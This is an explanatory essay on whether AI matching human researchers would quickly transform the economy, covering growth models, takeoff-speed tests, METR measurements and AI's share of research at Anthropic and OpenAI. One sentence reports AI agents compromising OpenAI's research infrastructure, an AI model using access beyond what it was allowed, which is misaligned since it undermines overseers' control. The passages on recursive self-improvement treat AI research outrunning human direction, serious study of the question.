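# Whether AI that matches human researchers and engineers would rapidly transform the economy

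## The claim and the ideas needed to test it

Economic growth in rich countries depends largely on research, because output per person rises when people find better ways of making things. If artificial intelligence (AI) could do that research as well as people, progress might no longer depend on how many scientists and engineers a society can train. Some forecasters conclude that AI systems that matched human researchers would speed up technological progress, and then the whole economy, within a few years. Others, many of them economists, expect gradual change even if such systems arrive, because experiments take time, computing power is scarce, and factories and hospitals are slow to change.

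The forecast of rapid change joins five claims:

1. AI reaches human-level research capability.
2. Companies and laboratories run many copies of it, which multiplies the world's research effort.
3. AI itself, and then other technologies, improve faster.
4. Firms change how they produce goods and services.
5. Total output grows faster.

Any of these can be true even if the next one is false. A company might own a system as good as its best researchers but lack the chips to run many copies. Much more research might yield little if the remaining problems are hard enough. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes another possibility, a "narrow" acceleration in which AI algorithms improve faster and faster but economic growth does not speed up. And a new drug or battery adds nothing to output until a company makes and sells it.

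Faster growth also does not strictly need every step. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of growth models, Trammell and Korinek (2023) conclude that machines able to replace workers in production would raise growth dramatically even without automated research, whereas automated research alone might not.

Human-level research capability is the ability of an AI system to make technical improvements at least equal to those of human researchers, unaided and at no greater cost. A system that matches a good engineer but costs a thousand times the engineer's salary to run adds almost nothing to the world's research, and one that needs a person to choose every problem can work only as fast as that person chooses them. The capability is narrower than artificial general intelligence, which Trammell and Korinek define as the ability to do all cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled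 humans. An AI with human-level research capability could be superb at designing chips but poor at negotiating and unable to do physical work.

Cunningham and colleagues, who use nearly the same definition, distinguish between being able to automate research and actually automating it. Companies could keep employing people in research after machines can do the work, because adoption is slow or regulators require human involvement.

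### From Good's argument to the companies' targets

The statistician I. J. Good (1962) set out the first half of the argument in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He imagined a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby at many times the expense, and then, for a little more money, one with that of the baby Newton. People would educate this last machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good expected an "explosive development in science" to follow, with progress far faster than ever before, and guessed, wrongly, that it would happen in 1978. He mentioned the economy only briefly, remarking that low-grade robots designed by the main machines would cause unemployment. An editor's note at the end of the essay cautioned that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a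 very good artificial intelligence would need a very long time to make headway.

Good gave the idea its lasting form in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better one, and Good wrote that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. He thought it more probable than not that this would happen within the twentieth century, according to the passages collected at organism.earth.

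Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. As Cunningham and colleagues point out, an explosion need not follow if each improvement makes the next one harder to find, or if the process has to wait for something the machine cannot supply. Suppose one generation of machines improves on its predecessor by 10 percent, the next by 5 percent, the next by 2.5 percent, and so on. The machines keep improving forever, but the total gain never exceeds about 21 percent. Only measurement can show whether real AI research behaves like this, and Good had no data.

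AI companies have since made the idea a goal with a target date. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Anthropic uses the term "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and its *When AI builds itself* says that "we are not there yet". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, put the chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60 percent.

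These are the aims and forecasts of companies that sell AI, and they concern AI research only. Anthropic itself cautions that recursive improvement would not imply an immediate change in industrial production. However intelligent a system is, it would take decades to observe what a drug does over decades of use. People also already let machines do less than they could. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks while it tightened controls.

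### Productivity and substitution

A country's output can grow because more people work, because they have more machines and buildings, or because the same labour and capital produce more. Total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital, captures the last of these and is economists' usual measure of the level of technology. Suppose that in one year output and the capital stock each grow by 3 percent and hours worked grow by 1 percent, and that capital earns a third of all income and labour two-thirds. Weighted by those shares, the combined inputs grow by about 1.7 percent, and TFP growth accounts for the remaining 1.3 percentage points of output growth.

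In *AI and Our Economic Future*, the economist Charles Jones notes that output per person in the United States has grown by roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years, which doubles it every 35 years. That period includes electrification, the car and the computer, so a technology can transform daily life while the growth rate stays about the same.

How far a fast-improving technology lifts the whole depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how easily one input or task can replace another. Take a firm that develops products in two tasks, design and testing, which count equally. AI makes design faster, and testing stays as it was. The standard formula for combining the two is

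Y = (½X₁^ρ + ½X₂^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ,

where Y is the firm's output, X₁ the amount of design work and X₂ the amount of testing. If all three start at 1, output rises to the following levels:

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Design 10 times faster | Design 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | just under 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 5.5 | 500.5 |

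With an elasticity of one half, even infinitely fast design could only double output, because testing would become a bottleneck, a task that improves slowly and limits total output however fast the other tasks improve. The firm can raise this ceiling by moving staff from design to testing. If half the staff began in design and all of them moved, the ceiling would rise from two to four times the original output, but no further. Above an elasticity of one there is no ceiling, since enough design can make up for a shortage of testing.

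The same number also matters for growth in the economy as a whole. According to Trammell and Korinek, the elasticity between capital and labour is no greater than one today, so adding machines does not sustain growth by itself, and rich countries have depended on technology that makes each worker more productive. Their central question about AI is whether it will make capital a close enough substitute for labour to drive growth on its own.

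### How research turns into progress

Economists describe research with an idea production function, an equation that gives the rate of technical progress from the amount of research effort and the level of technology already reached. A common version is

g = αS^λ A^(−β).

In this equation, g is the growth rate of technology, S is research effort, or roughly the effective number of researchers, and A is the level of technology. The constant α only sets the scale. The exponent λ measures how much progress increases when more research is done at the same time. It is below one when researchers duplicate each other's work, so that twice as many of them make less than twice the progress. The exponent β measures how quickly research gets harder as technology advances. When it is positive, the easier discoveries come first and each further step takes more effort.

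Suppose λ is one half, β is one, and the level of technology, A, starts at 1 and grows at 2 percent a year. The world then quadruples its researchers overnight. Since the square root of four is two, growth jumps to 4 percent. But technology gets harder to improve as it advances, so if the number of researchers then stays fixed, growth falls back to 2 percent after 25 years, when A has doubled. To keep growth at 4 percent, the world would have to quadruple its researchers again by the time A doubled, in about 18 years, and once more for every later doubling. A single large increase in research effort therefore speeds up growth only temporarily, and sustaining the faster growth requires effort to keep increasing.

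Economists call the ratio λ/β the returns to research effort, r. It is the number of times a technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In the example, r is one half.

The historical record fits an equation with a positive β. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split growth into the effective number of researchers multiplied by the productivity of each, and measured both over time across industries, products and firms. Research effort rose substantially in nearly every case, while research productivity fell sharply. Their best-known example is Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. Maintaining that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so each contributes less than an eighteenth as much to the growth rate.

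That is partly bad news for anyone who expects research to accelerate, but the same industry also shows how much growing effort can achieve. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, investment in semiconductors rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2011, while the computing power of a chip rose about a millionfold. That is about 20 doublings of computing power for a little over four doublings of investment, or nearly five for each doubling of effort, although some of the gain came from economies of scale. Ideas can therefore become much harder to find while returns to research stay high. The forecast of rapid change depends on whether r is greater than one in a field where the technology itself supplies the researchers, and estimates for AI algorithms fall on both sides of one.

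### What would count as rapid

Some economists would call a doubling of the growth rate rapid. If growth rose from 2 to 4 percent a year, output would double in about 18 years instead of 35, and over a 70-year life it would grow nearly sixteenfold instead of fourfold. Accelerations of this size and larger have happened before, but they took centuries. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice and publishes research on AI, estimates that growth was almost zero before farming, perhaps 0.1 percent a year after it, and more than 1 percent during the industrial revolution.

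Growth of 30 percent a year would double output every 2.6 years, far faster than anything in that record. Many authors call growth above about this level "explosive". Others reserve the word for growth whose rate keeps rising, so they would not apply it to an economy that grew by a steady 30 percent every year.

In 2018, the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test for whether takeoff, the transition from an ordinary economy to one transformed by AI, is slow or fast. It is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and fast if the one-year doubling comes first. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes another version that uses eight years and two years instead. Even a four-year doubling means growth of 19 percent a year, about six times the recent pace of the world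 economy. Christiano expected slow takeoff because he thought weaker AI systems would come before stronger ones and would already be very useful, but he still gave fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

The LessWrong post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* argues that smooth progress in AI can still fail the test. A commenter there worked out roughly where the boundary lies, assuming AI output simply adds to human output. If human output is set at 1 and AI output triples every year, the economy first doubles within a year when AI output starts that year equal to human output, because the total then goes from 2 to 4. Four years earlier, AI produced about one eightieth of human output, so the total had grown from barely more than 1 to 2. That is just short of doubling, but ordinary growth in human output makes up the difference, so takeoff barely counts as slow.

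If AI output grows tenfold a year, the economy first doubles within a year when AI output starts that year at only an eighth of human output. Over the four years before that, the economy has grown by little more than an eighth. This is a fast takeoff, even though AI output never jumped. The same commenter, who had once put the chance of fast takeoff at 30 percent, raised it to 40 or 50 percent, with most of that probability close to the boundary with slow takeoff. The calculation changes if people and AI complement each other, producing more together than they would separately. Weaker systems then add to output earlier, and even modest complementarity slows the takeoff considerably.

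## How much research and engineering AI does now

As of late 2026, AI writes most of the code at Anthropic, and at OpenAI it completes nearly half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. People still choose what to study and decide which results to trust, so AI has not reached human-level research capability, which requires it to work unaided. The gap varies greatly by type of work. It is smallest where the goal is fixed and a computer can score the result, and most of the striking test results come from such tasks.

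### Tasks with a fixed goal

The best-known measure of what AI can do alone is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. It comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed people with relevant expertise on software and research tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and its time horizon is the length at which a curve fitted to its results crosses 50 percent. A model that completes nearly all ten-minute tasks, half of the one-hour tasks and few of the eight-hour ones has a time horizon of one hour, even if it spends only minutes on each task.

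In March 2025 the best models had a time horizon of about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, on a new and harder set of tasks. It found that time horizons double about every 3.6 months, or grow roughly tenfold a year.

The longest of these estimates are rough. According to METR's progress report for February 2026, most tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less, so METR had to build longer ones as models improved. Timothy Lee noted in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that the plausible range for one model ran from 5 to 66 hours.

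The tasks also leave out much of what makes ordinary work difficult. A computer can score all of them, so none depends on taste. None involves coordinating or competing with other agents, and few require careful use of a limited resource or penalize mistakes. METR's researchers listed these differences themselves. Because of them, a time horizon of 27 hours on such tasks does not imply a 27-hour horizon on a messy research project. Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* goes further, concluding from these differences and METR's small sample of human testers that the measure shows almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers. That goes too far, since a system that completes day-long programming tasks can save a great deal of labour even if it does nothing else.

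Anthropic runs another test whenever it releases a model. It gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. The model can choose its method, but the code must still pass the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster, so models overtook people at this kind of work within a year. The size of the gain depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so a 52-fold gain on this test does not make Anthropic's training of its real models 52 times faster.

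Agents have done much less where people have already found most of the easy improvements. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible, volunteers have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two since May 2024. METR (2026) used the contest to try out a new measure, the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an AI agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent is cheaper than the person only below that budget. METR estimated, very roughly, that each 1 percent gain in speed took people 16 hours of work and cost about $2,500. It then started six AI models from a recent record and let each spend up to $10,000 per run. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5 percent and GPT-5.5 about 1 percent, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were noise. The expenditure horizons ranged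 from zero to $3,300.

Human-level research capability requires that AI cost no more than people. In this contest, the better agents met that condition for small improvements but not for larger ones, because their progress stalled while people could make further improvements by spending more. The result dates from July 2026, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since.

Agents did far better on a newer problem. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of them an open question in AI safety, roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score is the share of the gap a method recovers between how well the weak model does by itself and how well the strong model does when trained on correct answers. If those were 60 and 80 percent accuracy, a method that reached 70 percent would recover half the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23 percent in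 roughly a week. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them, shared their findings with one another, and recovered 97 percent.

The agents worked for 800 hours in total, perhaps ten times as long as the two people, but the computing cost only $18,000, or about $22 an hour. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. The project is good evidence that agents can search for a method when their results can be scored numerically, but much of research has no such score.

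### Judging what is worth doing

AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test of how agents do research without a score to work toward. A team based at Princeton asked the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers to write down their main research questions. The team then gave AI agents six days and thousands of dollars for computing and model use to answer the same questions. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

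The two agents had proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but soon dropped them because of poor or made-up data. Within a day they had given up their most ambitious aims, and neither fundamentally changed its approach afterwards. When automated reviews pointed out weaknesses, the agents added caveats to their findings and carried on. Both finished with hours left and more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

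Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers, and may have preferred the approach they had taken themselves. Still, the agents' logs record specific failures of judgement, independent of the reviewers' opinion, and the agents left half their money unspent, so they did not run short of resources.

Anthropic tested a smaller kind of judgement, choosing the next step. It searched records of researchers working with Claude and found 129 moments when the researcher's next step sent the work off course. It showed various models only the record up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then decided whether the model or the researcher had chosen the better step. The best model of November 2025 won 51 percent of these comparisons, and the best of April 2026 won 64 percent.

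The researcher is known to have chosen badly at all of these moments, so even a mediocre suggestion has a fair chance of being better. Anthropic ran the same comparison on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, and the models' suggestions won only about 20 percent of the time. A researcher who is stuck could gain from asking such a model, but would probably do worse by handing it every decision.

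Choosing between whole projects seems harder still for AI. Anthropic finds that Claude remains far behind people at choosing goals, and counts research taste, including deciding which problems matter, as a human advantage for now. OpenAI's researchers likewise think AI is worse than they are at picking promising directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian account of a report the company published in November. One of them doubted that people would keep this advantage for long. Anthropic also thinks AI may acquire research taste, as it has other abilities it once lacked.

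Anthropic also argues that research may not need much taste, because paradigm-shifting ideas come years apart and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. In its view, AI would speed up research considerably even if people had to choose every direction, since each person could direct far more work. This is plausible for AI research, where experiments are mostly software, but progress would then depend more on how quickly people can choose directions.

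### AI's share of the work at Anthropic and OpenAI

As of May 2026 Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic does not reward staff for how many lines they write, but it still thinks productivity almost certainly rose less than eightfold.

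Some of the extra code is for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer overseeing it estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic would hardly have spent an engineer's time that way, so it did not gain four years of useful labour. For such reasons, METR's survey of AI use among technical workers (2026) distinguished between speed (how much less time a task takes with AI) and value (how much more useful the work is to the person, the team or its leaders).

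In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation ran 3.1 agent-workdays, of eight hours each, for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents ran for fewer hours than people worked. By October, each researcher was running 5.7 agent-workdays a day, 11 times as many as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026).

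An agent can spend an hour on an approach that fails, so these ratios do not mean that OpenAI has several times as many researchers as before. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, or about $600,000 over a working year, and the heaviest tenth of users each used $23,000 or more a day. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower than its list prices, but the median figure is already comparable to what a highly paid engineer earns.

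OpenAI estimates that between March and October 2026, the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed by themselves rose from 23 to 46 percent, and the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13 to 35 percent. Researchers may have changed what they delegated as the models improved, so the increase may not be due only to better models. The share varies more between kinds of work than between shorter and longer tasks. The table's figures for kinds of work come from OpenAI's report and the Russian account of it, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*.

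| Kind of work at OpenAI | Tasks that agents completed alone |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

Agents also need help with many of the longer tasks they complete. OpenAI reported in September that a person had intervened at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully in the previous six months. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the text that agents produced.

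In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses internal company data to challenge forecasts based on time horizons. Naam requires an 80 percent success rate because people need to be able to rely on the result, and calculates that agents can meet it on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's tests give lengths 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam also finds that the task length at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than those forecasts implied.

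The gap is smaller at 50 percent success. Agents at OpenAI completed 46 percent of tasks lasting two to four hours, so their time horizon there is probably around two hours, roughly a tenth of METR's highest figure. Much of the remaining gap may arise because METR times skilled programmers who are new to the task, and, as Naam says, an expert who knows the field may be up to ten times faster. The slower growth is a more serious objection than the gap. AI could be improving more slowly at real work than at tests, or researchers could be handing over harder tasks as the models get better, and OpenAI's figures are consistent with either explanation.

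The main ideas still come mostly from people. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and the researchers who worked on its pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, they described working out some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said their idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in safety monitoring and in post-training, the later stage that shapes a model's behaviour, still credited people with all the ideas they named, Infobae reported.

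### Why faster coding need not mean equally faster research

Research uplift is how many times faster a researcher or a whole research programme works with AI than without it. It is usually smaller than the speed-up in the tasks AI does best, because the rest of the work still takes time.

Suppose a researcher spends 20 hours of a 40-hour week coding and 20 hours reading, planning and interpreting results, and every project needs the two in the same proportion. If AI makes coding eight times faster, a project that took 40 hours takes 22.5, of which 2.5 are coding, so the researcher's uplift is about 1.8. If coding took no time, the project would still take 20 hours and the uplift would be 2. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. To reach an uplift of 4, even with instant coding, the researcher would have to do everything else twice as fast.

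As AI produced more of Anthropic's code, human review became a bottleneck, and the company now has Claude read every proposed change before it can merge. Anthropic later found that automated reviews like these would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Staff also come up with far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

The eightfold rise in code nevertheless suggests a substantial uplift. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued that under standard economic assumptions, this rise implies that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's effective output. With strictly fixed proportions, as in the example above, research and the useful code that goes with it could at most double, so an eightfold rise would be impossible. Researchers must therefore be using extra code in place of other work, for instance by running several versions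 of an experiment instead of thinking hard about which one to run.

The formula that combines two equally important tasks shows how much this helps. If the elasticity of substitution is one, people keep dividing their time equally, and eight times as much code yields about 2.8 (√8) times as much research. If the elasticity is one half, they shift most of their time away from coding and still get about 2.7 times as much research. This figure falls toward 2 as substitution becomes impossible.

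Kwa's conclusion depends on each line of code being as good and as concise as before AI, and some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the conclusion. Code that is easier to produce might also be worth less. A commenter on Kwa's note reported that they could test more product ideas at a lower cost but found good ones about as often as before.

The people doing the work report larger gains. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 research staff, and the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because the sample was small and people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

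METR had good reason for that last doubt. In a 2025 trial, it asked 16 experienced developers to list real tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and allowed AI on a random half of the tasks. The developers expected AI to make them 24 percent faster, according to IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?*. They took 19 percent longer with AI, and afterwards still believed it had made them 20 percent faster. The tools of early 2025 are long out of date, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current AI. But developers may well still misjudge how much AI speeds them up, since better tools do not make it easier to estimate how long a task would have taken without them.

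When METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, it could not get a reliable result. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and they were probably the ones who gained most from it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who signed up, and it could not reliably time people who ran several agents at once. METR (2026) thinks AI likely sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but its data probably understate the increase. Any trial that requires some people to work without AI will become harder to run as AI becomes more useful.

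Asking about trade-offs avoids some of these problems. OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40 percent of their team's headcount. If six people with agents are worth as much as ten without, the agents multiply each person's labour by about 1.7. That is well below the fourfold gain at Anthropic, though the answers are hypothetical and concern a different company. In a separate question, the median respondent would have given up 30 percent of the team's computing power.

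Even a real uplift in researchers' labour may not speed up AI progress by the same factor, because progress also depends on computing power. If the pace of progress rises with the square root of the uplift, for example, a fourfold uplift doubles the pace. If the pace rises with the uplift to the power of 0.3, doubling it takes a tenfold uplift.

That difference underlies a dispute over Anthropic's poll. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive, I would radically shorten my timelines*, a post by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, treated a real fourfold gain as momentous. It called on Anthropic to disclose the poll question and how long people spent on it, and to give its own estimate of how much faster its staff work. Anthropic had called the overall result plausible but had not drawn such a dramatic conclusion.

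In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz recalls that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15 to 30 percent in 2026. The documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, released in the autumn, gave an estimate of at least 50 percent.

### METR's assessment of the pace at Anthropic

METR has since tried to measure the pace directly in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its staff examined Anthropic's internal data on models, training and computing power, and interviewed about 15 key employees. METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access to their models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

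Publicly, METR relied mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. According to Naam, a gain of about five points on the original index has coincided with a doubling of the time horizon at 80 percent success. Even a steady gain in points therefore means that time horizons grow exponentially, and if points rise twice as fast, time horizons double in half the time.

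Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate includes unreleased models, and an earlier estimate that left out the most recent of these was about 1.7. After weighing the rest of the evidence, most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

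A change this large needs an explanation, because research usually runs into diminishing returns and AI progress relies heavily on growing computing power. METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI's help with research, but believes other causes played a large part in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

The size and cause of the acceleration are both open to challenge. METR says it might have overestimated the acceleration, in part because Anthropic's early progress may have been unusually slow, which would mean that some of the later speed-up was the company catching up with its rivals. Naam adds that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, though their analysis does not settle how much AI contributed.

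The index also favours tasks with checkable answers. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that progress had sped up on three of four measures of AI capability. All three focus on programming and mathematics, where companies can most easily train models by checking their answers automatically. But METR thinks the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world impact, and sees signs that some growth rates have risen further in recent months.

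OpenAI's numbers show much less acceleration. On its internal version of the Epoch index, OpenAI's best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with the 14 points a year that Epoch estimates for frontier models since late 2024. That is only 17 percent faster, while OpenAI's use of agents grew many times over. The comparison is loose because the two periods overlap and cover different models, but it suggests that a doubling at Anthropic should not be treated as typical of the industry.

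Anthropic's staff now report much larger gains from AI than in March. The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that staff who used the company's most capable internal model estimated their output at around 12 times what it would have been without AI. That is about double what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If those estimates are accurate and AI caused the whole acceleration, a twelvefold uplift made progress 1.9 times as fast. The pace would then rise with roughly the 0.26 power of uplift, and doubling it would take an uplift of about 15. If staff overestimate their uplift threefold, so that the true uplift is 4, the power is about 0.46 and an uplift of about 4.5 would double the pace. The estimates come from informal polls on the company's messaging system, so they don't settle the disagreement over how much uplift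 it takes to double the pace.

METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, although its view of individual bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. Outsiders cannot check this judgement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify, but wrote that publishing what drives the speed-up would risk showing others how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish also said METR had concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Anthropic's staff told METR that the gains so far come mainly from AI assisting people, but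 METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more.

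## How AI that improves AI could speed itself up

METR attributes most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI that assists people. As long as people do an essential part of the research, their number limits how fast it can go. If AI could do all of it, the research would produce the AI researchers that carry it out, and each improvement could bring the next one sooner.

Each cycle of this loop begins with AI systems looking for better software, which here means everything except the chips, including training algorithms, model designs, training data and the tools a model can use. The systems run experiments to find out which changes work. When a change works, a model of a given quality needs less computing power to train or run. The company can then use its existing chips to run more copies or train a more capable model, and the larger or better AI workforce looks for the next change.

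Better chips also run better chip-design software, which helps engineers design still better chips, but this loop has not caused an explosion so far. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) write in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI may differ in how much of the work it could take over from people. The paper's authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.

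A company can also use a better AI model for research almost at once, whereas a better chip takes years to manufacture and install. Researchers therefore often ask whether software improvements alone could sustain an acceleration if the stock of chips never grew. This assumption is deliberately strict, because companies keep buying chips, which makes an acceleration easier.

### How many researchers the chips could run

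Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10^13 tokens a day, a token being a word or part of a word. To convert tokens into labour, they use a set of AI research tasks on which models produced 5 × 10^5 tokens, on average, in runs of up to eight hours. If that is one researcher's working day, the workforce is

10^13 ÷ (5 × 10^5) = 2 × 10^7,

or 20 million researchers. The number of tokens in a day's work could be ten times higher or lower, so the range runs from 2 million to 200 million. AI companies now employ thousands.

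The calculation assumes that AI as good as an expert researcher needs no more computing power to run than today's models, and that the company uses all its computing power for research and none for customers. The weakest assumption is that the text a model writes in eight hours amounts to a full day of expert work. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, points out that the first systems to match experts might need thousands of seconds to do the thinking an expert does in one. At that rate, ten million of them would do the work of a few thousand people.

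If an AI researcher's day took a thousand times as many tokens as Chan and colleagues assume, OpenAI's chips could run 20,000 AI researchers. If nine-tenths of the chips still served customers, the rest could run only 2,000, which would not transform a company that already employs many researchers. But if efficiency kept doubling every 4.5 months, roughly its recent pace, that AI workforce would be ten times larger in 15 months. High initial computing needs would therefore delay a huge workforce more than prevent it.

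A one-time increase in the research workforce, even a huge one, would speed up progress only temporarily. AI that improves AI matters because it could keep that workforce growing.

### When progress speeds up and when it fades

Forethought illustrates the two possibilities with an AI system that writes one research paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the efficiency of AI, so after two months the same chips can run two systems. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18. Two systems need three months to write six papers, and four systems need 4.5 months to write 18. Progress slows because the number of papers needed for each doubling grows faster than the number of systems writing them.

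Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers. Two systems write them in a month and a half. If each doubling continues to take one and a half times as many papers as the last, the third takes a little over a month and the fourth less than a month. Each doubling still takes more work, but the number of systems grows faster. Progress speeds up only if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the one before.

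The general condition comes from the idea production function, written here for the amount of progress per unit of time instead of the growth rate:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ.

A is the level of AI software and E is research effort. When people do the research, E depends on hiring. When AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips, E depends on the software, because AI that is twice as efficient to run gives twice as many researchers. E is then equal to kA for some constant k, and putting this into the equation gives

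dA/dt = cA^(1+λ−β), with c = k^λ.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, g = cA^(λ−β). Each doubling of A doubles the workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, while the greater difficulty of the remaining problems divides it by 2^β. Growth therefore speeds up if λ is greater than β, that is, if the returns to research effort, r = λ/β, are greater than one.

The table shows how much r matters if the first doubling takes a month and researchers do not duplicate each other's work (λ = 1). Forethought considers a doubling time of a month or two plausible soon after AI takes over the research.

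| Returns to research effort (r) | Days taken by each of the first five doublings | Days until software is 32 times better |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 30, 41, 55, 74, 100 | 300 |
| 1 | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 | 150 |
| 1.4 | 30, 25, 20, 17, 14 | 106 |
| 3 | 30, 19, 12, 8, 5 | 74 |

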